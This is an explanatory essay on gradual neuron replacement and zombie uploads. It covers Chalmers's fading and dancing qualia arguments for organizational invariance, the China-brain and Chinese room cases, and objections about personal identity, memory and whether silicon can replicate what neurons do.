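# Fading Qualia, Gradual Neuron Replacement and the Possibility of Zombie Uploads

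## Uploading, functional organization and zombies

In the thought experiment of gradual neuron replacement, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with digital devices until no neurons remain. Each device takes in the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends on the signals that neuron would have sent, so the rest of the brain keeps working as before and the person behaves as before. If asked, the patient says that colours look as bright as ever and that their head still aches. Philosophers disagree about whether, at the end, the patient still has a headache or any other experience.

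*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. An *upload* is a digital system built to reproduce the functional organization of a particular person's brain, roughly the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. A *zombie upload* would behave exactly as the person would but have no experience. Nobody could identify one by talking to it, because it would describe headaches in the same words the person would use. Whether an upload that did have experiences would be the same person as the original person is a separate question.

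In gradual uploading, digital parts replace the brain piece by piece while it keeps working, so there is only ever one running system. In scan-and-copy uploading, a machine records the structure of the whole brain in one pass, and someone builds a second system from the record. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expects some people to object that this makes only a copy and leaves the original in the old body.

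The zombie at issue here is a functional zombie, which has a conscious person's functional organization but lacks their cells and their experience. In philosophy, "zombie" usually means a physical duplicate of a human being, identical down to the last molecule, that lacks experience. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) observes in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that many people judge such a duplicate logically possible while accepting that any duplicate in the actual world would be conscious. Someone can accept that and still doubt that an upload would be conscious, because an upload has the organization of a brain in a different material. Some theorists think the material matters because experience depends on the brain's biochemistry or its quantum-mechanical properties.

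### Functional organization

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by giving the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs, along with rules for the outputs. The specification includes nothing else about the components. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of possible states, so that the causal relations among the parts match the rules.

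For example, a doorbell might ring only when someone has pressed the button in two successive seconds. It has two components, A and B, which are each either on or off and update once a second. A turns on if someone has just pressed the button, and otherwise turns off. B turns on if someone has just pressed the button and A was already on, and otherwise turns off. The bell rings while B is on.

Suppose an engineer builds this doorbell twice. In one version, A and B are electronic circuits, with a high voltage for on and a low voltage for off. In the other, they are two clerks, who each raise a flag for on and lower it for off. Both clerks watch the button, and the second also watches the first clerk's flag. The first press turns on only A. The next press turns on B as well, and the bell rings. If no one presses the button for one second after that, both turn off. Both versions go through the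 same steps for the same reasons, so the circuits and the clerks share a functional organization.

A different doorbell might contain a single dial with three positions. Each press moves the dial up one position until it reaches the top, where the bell rings. If a second passes without a press, the dial returns to the bottom. This doorbell behaves exactly like the others, but it has one component with three states where they have two components with two states each, so its organization is different at that level of description. Behaving the same way is a weaker condition than having the same organization, so a program that merely imitated a person's conversation would not count as an upload in the sense used here.

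Whether two systems have the same functional organization depends on the level at which they are described. If the clerks' whole office is treated as a single component, it has three states (both flags down, the first up, both up; the fourth combination never occurs) and matches the dial exactly. Brains also have organization at many levels. Chalmers says the two hemispheres could probably be described as a simple two-component system, though this would be of little use. He asks for a level fine enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. In the brain, he thinks, the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser one might be. By itself, this condition looks lenient, since even the one-dial description determines when the bell rings. This matters little for gradual replacement, which preserves the organization neuron by neuron.

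For Chalmers, two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time to count as the same. A sleeping twin of his, for example, might share his organization but certainly does not share his experiences. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states.

### The principle and the kind of possibility it concerns

According to Chalmers's principle of *organizational invariance*, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality as the original's. If the principle is true, a faithful upload of someone with a headache has an equally bad headache. Opponents have proposed two sorts of counterexample. In a case of *absent qualia*, the isomorph has no experience at all, as a zombie upload would. In a case of *inverted qualia*, the isomorph has experiences of a different kind,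 such as seeing blue where the original sees red.

Chalmers asks whether absent qualia are *nomologically possible*, meaning possible under the actual laws of nature. He grants that they are at least intelligible, and a zombie upload is easy to imagine. But he argues that being able to conceive of one counts against organizational invariance no more than being able to conceive of a world without relativity counts against Einstein. A patient deciding whether to undergo the surgery also wants to know what would happen under the actual laws.

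Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance concerns which physical properties give rise to experience, not how strong the connection is. Physicalists, who think that experience is nothing over and above physical processes, can therefore accept it, and so can property dualists, who think that experience is something further, tied to those processes by a law of nature. Andreas Mogensen adds in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if no conscious system can exist without neurons and glia (the brain's other main cells), because the laws of nature might tightly restrict which materials can realize the required organization. It could also be true even if material makes a difference in worlds with other laws. So the principle does not guarantee that anyone could build a conscious upload. It implies only that if someone built a true isomorph of a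 conscious brain, the result would be conscious.

### The population of China and the water pipes

Organizational invariance is related to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* criticizes a version in which pain is identical to a functional state. Functionalists considered it a merit of their view that creatures with a physiology unlike ours, such as aliens, could be in pain. Critics replied that the view would also allow pain in systems far less like a brain. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that at an MIT colloquium in 1974 Lawrence Davis described one such system, a giant robot whose inner workings are telephone lines and offices full of people. If the staff carry out the functions that a functionalist theory assigns to pain, the theory implies that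 the robot is in pain, whatever the staff feel.

Block's own case, published in 1978, uses the entire population of China. In the encyclopedia's version, each citizen has a list of phone numbers. At a set time, the citizens who serve as the input call the people on their lists, anyone whose phone rings calls the people on their own list, and so on. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The organizers have designed the lists so that this pattern matches the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain. Block thought it implausible that the population as a whole would then be in pain while no single member felt any, and many readers have agreed.

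John Searle reached a similar verdict in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), using the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. He understands none of them, and Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program. The brain simulator reply objected that a program might reproduce every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining that the man instead operates water pipes and valves laid out like the speaker's neurons, following instructions about which valves to open. He thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this response rests on different grounds. In the original room, Searle could appeal to the man's own failure to understand Chinese.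 In the waterworks, the man only keeps the system going, so the verdict rests on a feeling that plumbing does not understand things.

That feeling is weak evidence. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion suitably arranged neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Ray Kurzweil argued similarly against Searle in 2002 that brains work by shifting concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves, so Searle's reasoning would show that people do not understand anything either. Block himself, commenting on Searle's paper in 1980, objected that it relied on intuitions that certain things do not think and argued that we should sometimes set such intuitions aside, which could also be said of his own case.

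None of this shows that the population of China would be conscious. The result is what Chalmers calls a stand-off, in which each side has an intuition that the other does not share. Experiments offer little help, because an isomorph gives the same answers whether or not it feels anything.

The replacement story was meant to break the deadlock over Block's nation of people connected by telephone. When people consider that nation, they compare a brain with something that looks nothing like one and rely on their intuitions. The replacement story begins with a person who certainly has experiences and reaches the strange system by small steps, keeping the functional organization the same throughout. Anyone who thinks the final system feels nothing then has to say what the patients at the intermediate steps feel. The final system need not be made of silicon. Chalmers suggests replacing each neuron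 with a tiny person, or with a normal-sized person using a radio link, so that the series ends in something very like Block's nation.

The encyclopedia entry connects the story to Searle's Chinese room in much the same way. One of Otto's neurons fails, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that Searle, without Otto's knowledge, operates by radio from the room. When a light comes on, Searle works valves and switches as his program directs, and the artificial neuron releases its neurotransmitters when it should. As Otto's disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more of his brain. Nobody around Otto sees any change. If Otto himself is supposed to notice one, Searle's defenders need to explain when and why.

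### Replacement stories before 1995

The earliest version of the neuron-replacement thought experiment that Chalmers cites comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it in 1980 to make Searle's position look absurd. Searle had tied *intentionality*, the capacity of thoughts and words to be about things, to the causal powers of brain tissue, and had compared it with lactation. Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons replaced more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that kept each cell's inputs and outputs the same. He wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking as usual but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". He found this an astonishing thing to believe. His example concerned meaning, and a version about felt experience needs its own argument, because someone might lose one without losing the other.

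Steven Savitt applied gradual replacement to the brain simulator reply in 1982, in a further commentary on Searle's paper. Three years later Cuda used it to argue against what he called neural chauvinism, the view that only a creature with neurons can have a mind. These early versions were thought experiments used to argue about functionalism, and nobody was proposing to perform the procedure.

Moravec described a procedure for gradual uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and adapted it for a shorter piece, *After Life* (1989). He expected machines to overtake human beings in every field and wanted a way for people to keep up without ceasing to be themselves. In his account, a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain of a conscious patient. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models that layer, then adjusts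 it until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the layer's output and feed in the program's instead. Once the patient is satisfied that pressing the button makes no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the bypassed tissue, then repeats the process on each layer below until the skull is empty.

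Moravec asserts that the patient never loses consciousness. The button is meant to reassure, but it cannot show whether he is right, because if the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report no difference whether or not there was one. His procedure also uses different hardware from Pylyshyn's. Pylyshyn gave every cell its own chip, which may be called *chip-for-neuron replacement*. Moravec used *shared-computer replacement*, in which one conventional computer simulates many neurons and sends the results back to the brain. The difference hardly matters to a functionalist, but it matters a good deal to supporters of integrated information theory, who identify experience with a system's physical cause-effect structure and deny that an upload on an ordinary digital computer would be conscious.

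Searle told the story in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) to argue that experience and behaviour can each occur without the other. He gave it more than one ending. In one, the chips slowly leave the patient paralysed. In another, which Chalmers quotes at length, the patient's behaviour stays normal while their experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient sees nothing and wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice, which they no longer control, calmly report a red object. Chalmers objected to this ending three years later, asking what, in a brain whose organization had not changed, could correspond to the patient's horror.

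## The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments

Searle's patient goes blind while his own voice calmly reports a red object. Anyone who thinks that silicon produces no experience needs to explain what such a patient experiences, and in 1995 Chalmers argued that every available explanation is very hard to believe. His fading qualia argument concerns whether a functional isomorph of a conscious person would have any experience at all, and his dancing qualia argument concerns whether its experiences would be of the same kind as the person's. Each argument assumes that organizational invariance is false and derives a consequence that Chalmers thinks nobody should accept.

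### From Dave to Robot

In Chalmers's thought experiment, Dave is at a basketball game. The fans around him are shouting, the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms, the air smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. Robot is a functional isomorph of Dave with a silicon chip in place of every neuron. It is at the same game, takes in the same sights and sounds, and cheers when Dave would cheer. Chalmers casts himself as the person at the game, and the name Dave comes from retellings such as Mogensen's.

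1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, because silicon chips are the wrong material for it.
2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it, and all of them are functional isomorphs of Dave.
3. Since Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, experience must run out somewhere along the series. Either it disappears suddenly, so that one system has vivid experiences and the next has none, or it fades, so that some systems in between have experiences much weaker than Dave's.
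4. Sudden disappearance is very implausible.
5. Fading is very implausible.
6. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

To build the first system after Dave, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that has tiny transducers, devices that turn one kind of signal into another. The transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that used to reach the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other transducers convert the result into electrical and chemical outputs for the neighbouring cells. For the second system, the surgeons replace a neuron next to the first chip. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the transducers between them. As the replacements continue, a region of silicon spreads through the brain, with biochemistry only at its edges. Once it has taken over the whole brain,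 the only transducers left connect it to the body. If glia turn out to matter to the brain's organization, the surgeons replace them too.

Some critics deny that any chip could do everything a neuron does. If they are right, the series could not begin. Apart from this objection, premise 2 assumes little. The intermediate systems could be separate individuals, each watching their own game, so no single patient has to live through the whole series.

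If premise 4 were false, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of vivid experience. A surgeon could turn the experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. The surgeon could also replace the neuron in smaller steps, until changing a few molecules was enough to switch the experience on or off. Chalmers objects that this would require a sharp break in the laws of nature, unlike any that physicists know of, and that any location for it, such as half the neurons or a quarter of them, would be arbitrary. He admits that he cannot disprove such a break.

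For premise 5, he describes Joe, a system about halfway along the series. If experience fades, Joe sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Joe hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only a slight twinge where Dave's head throbs. But Joe is a functional isomorph of Dave, so he exclaims over the bright uniforms, claims to see many subtly different reds and may even complain about the noise. If people's judgments depend on how their brains work, Joe sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid.

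Joe would then be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, and he could never find out. Chalmers argues against this possibility from an observed regularity, without claiming that it is contradictory. Conscious beings who have the necessary concepts, reason normally and pay attention can judge their own experiences reasonably well. Joe has Dave's concepts and reasons as well as Dave does. If he could still be so badly mistaken, consciousness and cognition would be disconnected in a way that ordinary life gives us no reason to expect. Critics have looked for exceptions, such as patients who deny that they are blind.

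Robot troubles Chalmers much less. It also describes vivid experiences that, by assumption, it does not have, but it has no conscious subject who could be out of touch with their experience. Premise 5 concerns systems that still have some experience and misjudge it.

When experience fades in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, their functioning changes too, and a drowsy person does not usually believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, a dog's colour experience is presumably poorer than a human's, and a dog is also worse at telling colours apart. By contrast, Joe's visual system still distinguishes all the wavelengths that Dave's does, even though his experience is supposed to have weakened.

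The argument extends to isomorphs that look nothing like Robot, as long as a suitable series leads to them. Chalmers applies it to Searle's Chinese room. Tiny people first replace all of Dave's neurons, one person per neuron. Then one person takes over the work of two, keeping written records of each neuron's state. This continues until a single person does everything and most of the organization consists of causal relations among marks on paper. If each step preserves the organization, the same reasoning implies that the whole system has Dave's headache, though the person doing the work need not feel it.

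### The switch

If the fading qualia argument succeeds, Robot has experiences, but they might still differ in kind from Dave's. When the two of them look at a red apple, Robot might have the experience that Dave has when he looks at something blue. The series of systems between Dave and Robot doesn't rule this out. A system halfway along might see the apple as purple and call it red, but anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts mismatches of that sort. Unlike Joe, this system is right when it claims that its colours are intense or that two shades look different.

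Chalmers therefore argues in another way.

1. Suppose that Dave has a red experience when he looks at an apple and that Robot, his functional isomorph, has a blue one.
2. Divide the series from Dave to Robot into ten stages, each of which replaces another tenth of the brain. At least one stage must change the experience enough that a person who had it both ways could notice the difference.
3. Take the systems just before and just after that stage. Surgeons can give the earlier system a silicon backup for the part in which the two differ, along with a switch that connects either the original circuit or the backup to the rest of the brain.
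4. Flipping the switch makes the earlier system almost physically identical to the later one, so its experience changes to match.
5. Flipping the switch leaves the functional organization as it was, so the subject makes no new judgment and notices nothing.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying full attention could fail to notice such a large change in their own experience.
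7. So it is extremely implausible that Dave and Robot differ in this way.

Premise 2 rests on arithmetic. If each of ten stages changed the experience by less than the smallest difference a person can notice, the total change would be less than ten such differences, but red and blue are much further apart than that.

Chalmers calls the system just after the crucial stage Bill. For simplicity, he lets Dave be the system just before it and supposes that Bill sees the apple as fully blue. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Dave's head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as Dave's own circuit and stays synchronized with it, but its outputs go nowhere. Dave presumably still sees red, since the backup contributes nothing to his processing. Flipping a switch then replaces the connections from Dave's own circuit with the backup's. Dave now differs from Bill only in having an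 idle neural circuit in his head, which the surgeons could destroy. Bill sees blue, so Dave should see blue too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, Dave's experience dances between red and blue.

Dave does not notice, because the backup sends the rest of his brain the same signals that his own circuit would have sent, and his brain carries on as it would have without the flip. He does not jump in surprise, lose his train of thought or remark that something is strange, since any of these would be a difference in functioning. Some philosophers deny that judgments are functional states, and might say that Dave silently judges that the colour has changed. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain's processing could correspond to this extra judgment, so it would have to take place in something like a disembodied mind.

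The switch can also be used to argue against absent qualia. If experience fades between Dave and Robot, replacing some tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference to how vivid it is, and flipping the switch would make Dave's headache surge and subside without his noticing. The argument is weaker against the possibility that experience disappears suddenly. Mogensen cites evidence that ordinary conscious experience may come in separate frames with gaps between them. People would not notice these gaps because nobody is there to register them. Dave's failure to notice would be equally unsurprising if flipping the switch removed his experience entirely, whereas in the dancing case he is conscious throughout.

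### Why the swapped part is small

The choice of a tenth of the brain is arbitrary, and a larger part would be better in one respect, because the argument could exclude more inversions with fewer stages. If each stage replaces one *n*th of the brain, the argument cannot exclude an inversion that *n* unnoticeable changes could add up to. With ten stages, for example, it cannot exclude a shift from dark red to a slightly darker red if there are nine intermediate shades between them and no two neighbouring shades look different.

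But Chalmers concedes that if the switch controlled half of the brain, one could reasonably say that flipping it created a new person. That person would have no earlier experience of their own to compare with the blue apple, so it would be unsurprising if they noticed no change. He thinks that switching 20 or 25 percent of the brain might be acceptable, but that would still leave room for inversions made up of four or five unnoticeable changes.

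He has a better solution than adjusting the percentage. Colour experience probably does not depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could connect that whole area to the switch, and even the mildest noticeable inversion would have to happen in a single flip. *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, a paper on whether Chalmers's principle is compatible with another view of consciousness, sets up the experiment this way. It distinguishes all the brain activity that an experience of red requires from the core activity that makes it an experience of red rather than another colour, and connects only the circuit responsible for the core activity to the switch.

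### The loopholes Chalmers concedes

The switch does not cover every difference between isomorphs. If Robot runs a thousand times faster than Dave, none of its circuits will work in Dave's head. Surgeons could use circuits from a version of Robot slowed to Dave's pace, which leaves open only the possibility that speed itself alters qualia. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to affect them when nothing else about the hardware does.

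The switch cannot change a person's past either. Chalmers imagines that someone born in the northern hemisphere sees red where a physical twin born in the southern hemisphere sees green. He considers this unlikely, because birthplace would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain or anywhere nearby.

The loophole about history extends beyond this odd example. In *On an Argument for Functional Invariance* (2008), Michael Pelczar objected that arguments of this kind establish at most that experience stays the same between two stages of a single life with the same organization, not that two different people with the same organization have the same experiences. To get from Dave to Bill, Chalmers needs a further assumption, that two brains in the same physical condition have the same experiences whatever their pasts. People who think experience depends on the brain's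 present chemistry already accept this assumption, so Pelczar's objection doesn't help them. The objection also matters less for gradual uploading than for scan-and-copy uploading, because if the patient survives the gradual procedure, the brain at the start and the silicon at the end belong to the same life.

Very mild inversions remain possible, as the example of the two dark reds shows. Chalmers says he could accept them, since the difference would be too slight to be interesting, but he sees no reason why small inversions should be possible and large ones impossible. The argument might also fail for experiences outside a person's attention. Something at the edge of Dave's visual field could turn from red to green without his noticing, with or without the switch. Anyone relying on this objection would have to say that material affects experienced colour only where people are not attending,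 and presumably that the green turns back to red whenever Dave attends to it.

### Whether qualia are dancing now

Chalmers also argues that if experience depends on what the brain is made of, everyone's qualia might be dancing at this moment. Molecules in a living brain constantly move and change. Natural selection should keep the brain's functions fairly steady, because survival depends on them, but it does not act on properties that make no difference to functioning. If experience depends on some of those properties, the colour we experience when looking at the apple may be changing from second to second. Anyone who accepts that Dave could miss the change cannot dismiss this possibility by assuming that they would notice.

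This is a serious problem for someone who thinks experience depends on fine physical detail. It is less serious for someone who thinks experience requires neural tissue in general, because a neuron that has exchanged some of its atoms is still a neuron. Mogensen compares such biological theories to the fact that water is H2O. Water is still water after some of its H2O molecules are replaced with others. Chalmers thinks the only principled place to draw a line is at the level of function. A biological theorist will draw it around living tissue and then has to explain why it belongs there.

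Chalmers says that surgeons could in principle try the switch on him, and that he already knows he would report a constant red. He concedes that this would not prove organizational invariance, but he thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. However, his report would give an onlooker no evidence, because a subject whose qualia were dancing would say the same thing and feel just as sure of it.

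### CarboBob and SiliBob

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) make the most detailed objection to the switch. They agree that it would be very implausible for someone to have dancing qualia and report no change, but deny that the switch ever produces such a person.

Their subject, Bob, has a switch between his own visual cortex and a silicon copy. They call the system that includes the original cortex CarboBob and the one that includes the copy SiliBob. The two share a body and the rest of the brain. CarboBob sees the apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue. When someone flips the switch, the reports start coming from SiliBob instead of CarboBob. This is a change of experience, since the system now connected has a different experience from the one connected before, but it does not follow that any system has experienced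 a change. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of confusing the two. They think his wording encourages the confusion. When he writes that "my experience will change", he assumes there is only one subject. When he writes elsewhere of colours that dance before an "inner eye", he suggests that a small observer in the rest of the brain watches whatever the visual cortex displays.

They ask only whether the newly connected system experiences a change, and they argue that it does not. They do not insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people. One could reasonably count individuals by physical makeup or by functional organization, but they think either choice would settle the dispute in advance.

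Part of their case is that SiliBob would have to remember the earlier colour to experience a change. They suggest that people remember a sight by reactivating some of the mechanisms they used to see it. In SiliBob those mechanisms are silicon, so he both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue, and as far as he can tell it has always looked blue.

They also imagine a switch that instantly replaces Bob's entire brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the old one. A silicon Bob created this way would have the same experiences even if there had never been a carbon Bob, so the carbon Bob's red experience can make no difference to him. They think the same holds when the switch controls only the visual cortex. SiliBob's physical state just after the flip is what it would have been if he had been connected all along, and in that case he would have had no change to experience.

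Chalmers later replied that he agrees the subject notices nothing, and that this is one of his premises. He needs only that the red and blue experiences belong to the same subject, which is why he makes the swapped part small. Replacing a whole brain might produce a new person, but replacing a small part of the visual cortex seems unlikely to, and if a tenth of the brain is too much, he accepts 5 percent or less. He does not rely on Bob's own sense of being the same person, which would survive even a 75 percent replacement.

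Chalmers has the better case on identity. A stroke can destroy a large part of a patient's visual cortex, and nobody supposes that the patient has become a different person. The point about memory is harder to answer. If it is correct, Bob is right about how the apple looks to him after the flip but misremembers how it looked a second ago. That is less shocking than Joe's error about a headache he is having now.

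However, the appeal to memory works only if the colours appear one after the other. Suppose the switch controls only the circuits for the left half of Bob's visual field. After the flip, the left side of the apple looks blue and the right side looks red. Bob wrongly judges that the apple is the same colour all over, even though he can compare the two sides without relying on memory.

### Other objections to the switch

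*What Panpsychists Should Reject* argues that Dave's failure is stranger than change blindness, in which people miss large changes in a scene in front of them, because those people could notice the changes. If an experimenter asks them to attend to the feature that is changing, there is no reason to think they will keep missing it. Dave could stare at the apple, know exactly when the switch will flip, and still miss the change every time.

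An opponent can reply that the experiment is designed to make introspection fail, because the part of Dave's brain that keeps track of his experiences receives the same signals before and after the flip. Similarly, a brain in a vat that receives normal signals cannot tell that it has no body. This explains why Dave would not notice a change, but it also implies that introspection in everyone responds to signals that usually accompany an experience, whether or not the experience itself has changed. Opponents who make this reply have to accept that their own confidence about how things look to them depends on such signals too.

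In the self-published draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides argues that Dave might notice after all. If neurons behave partly at random, Dave's own circuit and its backup may drift into different states, even if they start out alike and follow the same rules. Each would send signals that a normal circuit could send, but switching rapidly between them might produce a sequence that neither could have produced alone. Aides compares this with two slightly different videos made by the same program. Each looks normal, but a third video that alternates between their frames looks wrong.

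Dave might well notice something in such a case, but he would notice it equally if both circuits were neural, because the irregular signals would cause it, not the silicon. Surgeons could also reset the backup to match Dave's circuit before each flip. And two circuits that behave at random may happen to match for a few seconds. If qualia depend on material, Dave's qualia would dance during those seconds without his noticing, which is all Chalmers needs for his argument.

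Another worry is that the switch proves too much. Dave fails to notice the flip because the backup sends the right signals to the rest of his brain, and how the backup works inside does not seem to matter. It could be an enormous table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs and contains nothing like a network of neurons. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses a version of the dancing qualia argument to support a much more permissive view than Chalmers's. In this view, it is a law of nature that experience depends only on the activity at the brain's input and output surfaces and on how the outputs depend on the inputs. A computer that ran a human body by looking up each response in a vast set of spreadsheets would therefore have the same experiences as the person whose brain it replaced.

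Chalmers has a partial defence. He has said that if surgeons gradually turned a brain into a system that could only play back one fixed sequence of states, its beliefs would disappear along the way. The fading qualia argument would not then apply, because it depends on the subject's beliefs staying the same. He could say something similar about the spreadsheets. Pelczar tries to block this response by first arguing that beliefs are a matter of inputs and outputs. Small tables are a problem even for those who reject that claim. If a table took over only the colour area of Dave's visual cortex, the beliefs he forms elsewhere in his brain would presumably survive. By Chalmers's reasoning, his colour experience should then survive too, although the organization inside that area would be gone.

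### Which argument is stronger

In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia much harder to accept than fading qualia. He thought an opponent might accept Joe's case, but Dave's experience changes abruptly while Dave is looking straight at the apple. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers had come to regard the fading qualia argument as the stronger of the two, but does not give Chalmers's reason.

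There is a good case for the later ranking, because the fading qualia argument concerns what one subject believes about their present experience. It does not require Joe to be the same person as Dave or to remember anything Dave saw, and nobody has to decide how much of a brain surgeons can replace before a new person appears. The switch in the dancing qualia argument depends on both identity and memory, and van Heuveln and colleagues attack it on those points. Pelczar's point about separate lives also has less force against the fading qualia argument, because the problem with Joe does not depend on comparing him with anyone's past.

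The switch still matters because the fading qualia argument does not address inverted qualia. Someone worried only about becoming a zombie upload can ignore the switch. If they also want to know whether their headaches and favourite colours will feel the same after uploading, they need the dancing qualia argument or another argument for the same conclusion.

### What would follow if the arguments succeed

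Chalmers offers both arguments as reasons to find organizational invariance plausible, but he says they do not prove it. An opponent can still believe in absent qualia by accepting that qualia disappear suddenly or that Joe is badly mistaken about his own experience, and can believe in inverted qualia by accepting that Dave does not notice his qualia switching back and forth. Chalmers compares his thought experiments with Schrödinger's cat, a case that every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for, although it does not establish which one is correct.

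Even if the arguments succeed, they support organizational invariance only as a law of nature. Chalmers gives two reasons why they do not establish it for every conceivable world. First, fading and dancing qualia are implausible but seem coherent. Second, even if they were contradictory, logic alone would show only that if one system has a certain experience, every system with the same organization has it too. Knowing that Dave or anyone else is conscious in the first place would still require experience.

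Chalmers calls the resulting position *nonreductive functionalism*. Organization determines experience, but experience need not be identical to organization, so the dispute between property dualists and physicalists stays open. Chalmers does not regard organizational invariance as a fundamental law and expects a deeper theory to explain it. The principle implies that an upload of Dave would feel what Dave feels, but it does not specify which kinds of organization produce experience, so it cannot be used to determine whether a machine is conscious when its organization matches no conscious being's.

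Panpsychism may be harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Panpsychists believe that the basic constituents of matter have some form of mentality, or at least an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness when they combine in the right way. A neuron, a circuit of vacuum tubes and a person who does a neuron's job contain very different numbers and arrangements of these constituents. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* argues that if replacing one with another never alters an experience, the inner nature of matter seems to play no part in what the experience is like. If a replacement does alter the experience, organizational invariance is false. Chalmers has shown sympathy for both panpsychism and organizational invariance, and the paper concludes that he and others should give up one of them.

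## Whether a digital part can do everything a neuron does

Chalmers's surgeons need a chip that affects the rest of Dave's brain exactly as a neuron did. Without one, they cannot build Joe, Robot or the second circuit that connects to the switch. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that silicon parts would not do the same things as living cells. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao argues that the brain's functions severely limit what could carry them out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws on both in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he suggests that consciousness may belong only to living things.

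### What the chip would have to copy

Chalmers asks only that the chip have the right input/output function. For a neuron, that covers a good deal:

- Spikes, the all-or-nothing electrical pulses that a neuron sends to other cells. These are probably the easiest to copy, though their timing can matter.
- Graded potentials, which are smaller changes in voltage that do not set off a spike. There is also local activity in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Cao notes that a dendrite can fire a small spike of its own and release neurotransmitter nearby with hardly any effect on the rest of the cell, so one neuron may contain several working units.
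- Diffusing chemicals. Nitric oxide, one of Cao's examples, passes straight through cell membranes, so it can affect cells that have no synapse with its source. Seth thinks a silicon part would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places.
- Plasticity. A neuron changes how it will respond in future by responding now. Cao suggests counting these internal changes among its outputs.
- Metabolism. Seth cites evidence from 2023 that some spikes protect the neuron that fires them by preventing a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such need, so its designers would have to work out when a living cell would have had it.
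- Electric fields. Ions moving across the membranes of many cells produce the slow rhythms that an EEG picks up. A chip that moves no ions would leave its living neighbours in a different field.

Glia and blood flow may belong on the list too. Cao cites research reporting that a kind of glial cell directly controls startle responses in fruit flies.

Nobody knows how much of this matters to experience. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith makes a case that the electrical rhythms matter. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at its own rate. Rhythms in the flies' brains usually matched the flicker of the large object, which flies tend to prefer. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the rhythms tended to match its flicker instead.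 This links the rhythms to attention, at least in flies, but it does not show that the field has any effect of its own. The rhythms could be a by-product of signals between cells, which chips might copy.

The artificial neurons in today's AI systems reproduce very little of what is on the list. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) describes them as mathematical functions far simpler than biological neurons. A chip for Dave would have to be much more elaborate.

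### Function and living material

Godfrey-Smith's objection to the idea that silicon could be conscious is that it would not do the same things as living cells, whereas other doubters often say that it is the wrong material, whatever it does. He is willing to call his view a kind of functionalism, in which the fine detail of what living cells do matters more than functionalists have supposed.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that functional similarity comes in degrees and that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes little sense. Two systems might reach the same decisions while one takes a few milliseconds longer, or while two processes that coincide in one are slightly out of step in the other. Chalmers requires a functional description detailed enough to determine behavioural dispositions, but behaviour can also be described in more or less detail. For example, Dave might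 lift his arm a millimetre higher than he did last time. Godfrey-Smith argues that the way Dave's brain works and the way he behaves both change more and more as the surgeons add chips, so there is no stage at which experience has faded while everything else has stayed fixed.

When Godfrey-Smith presented this argument at New York University, Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy. Given the same input twice, a neuron produces results that vary within some range. A chip only has to produce a result within that range, because the neuron could have produced the same result by chance. Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares single operations, whereas living cells keep changing as a result of what they do, so small differences accumulate.

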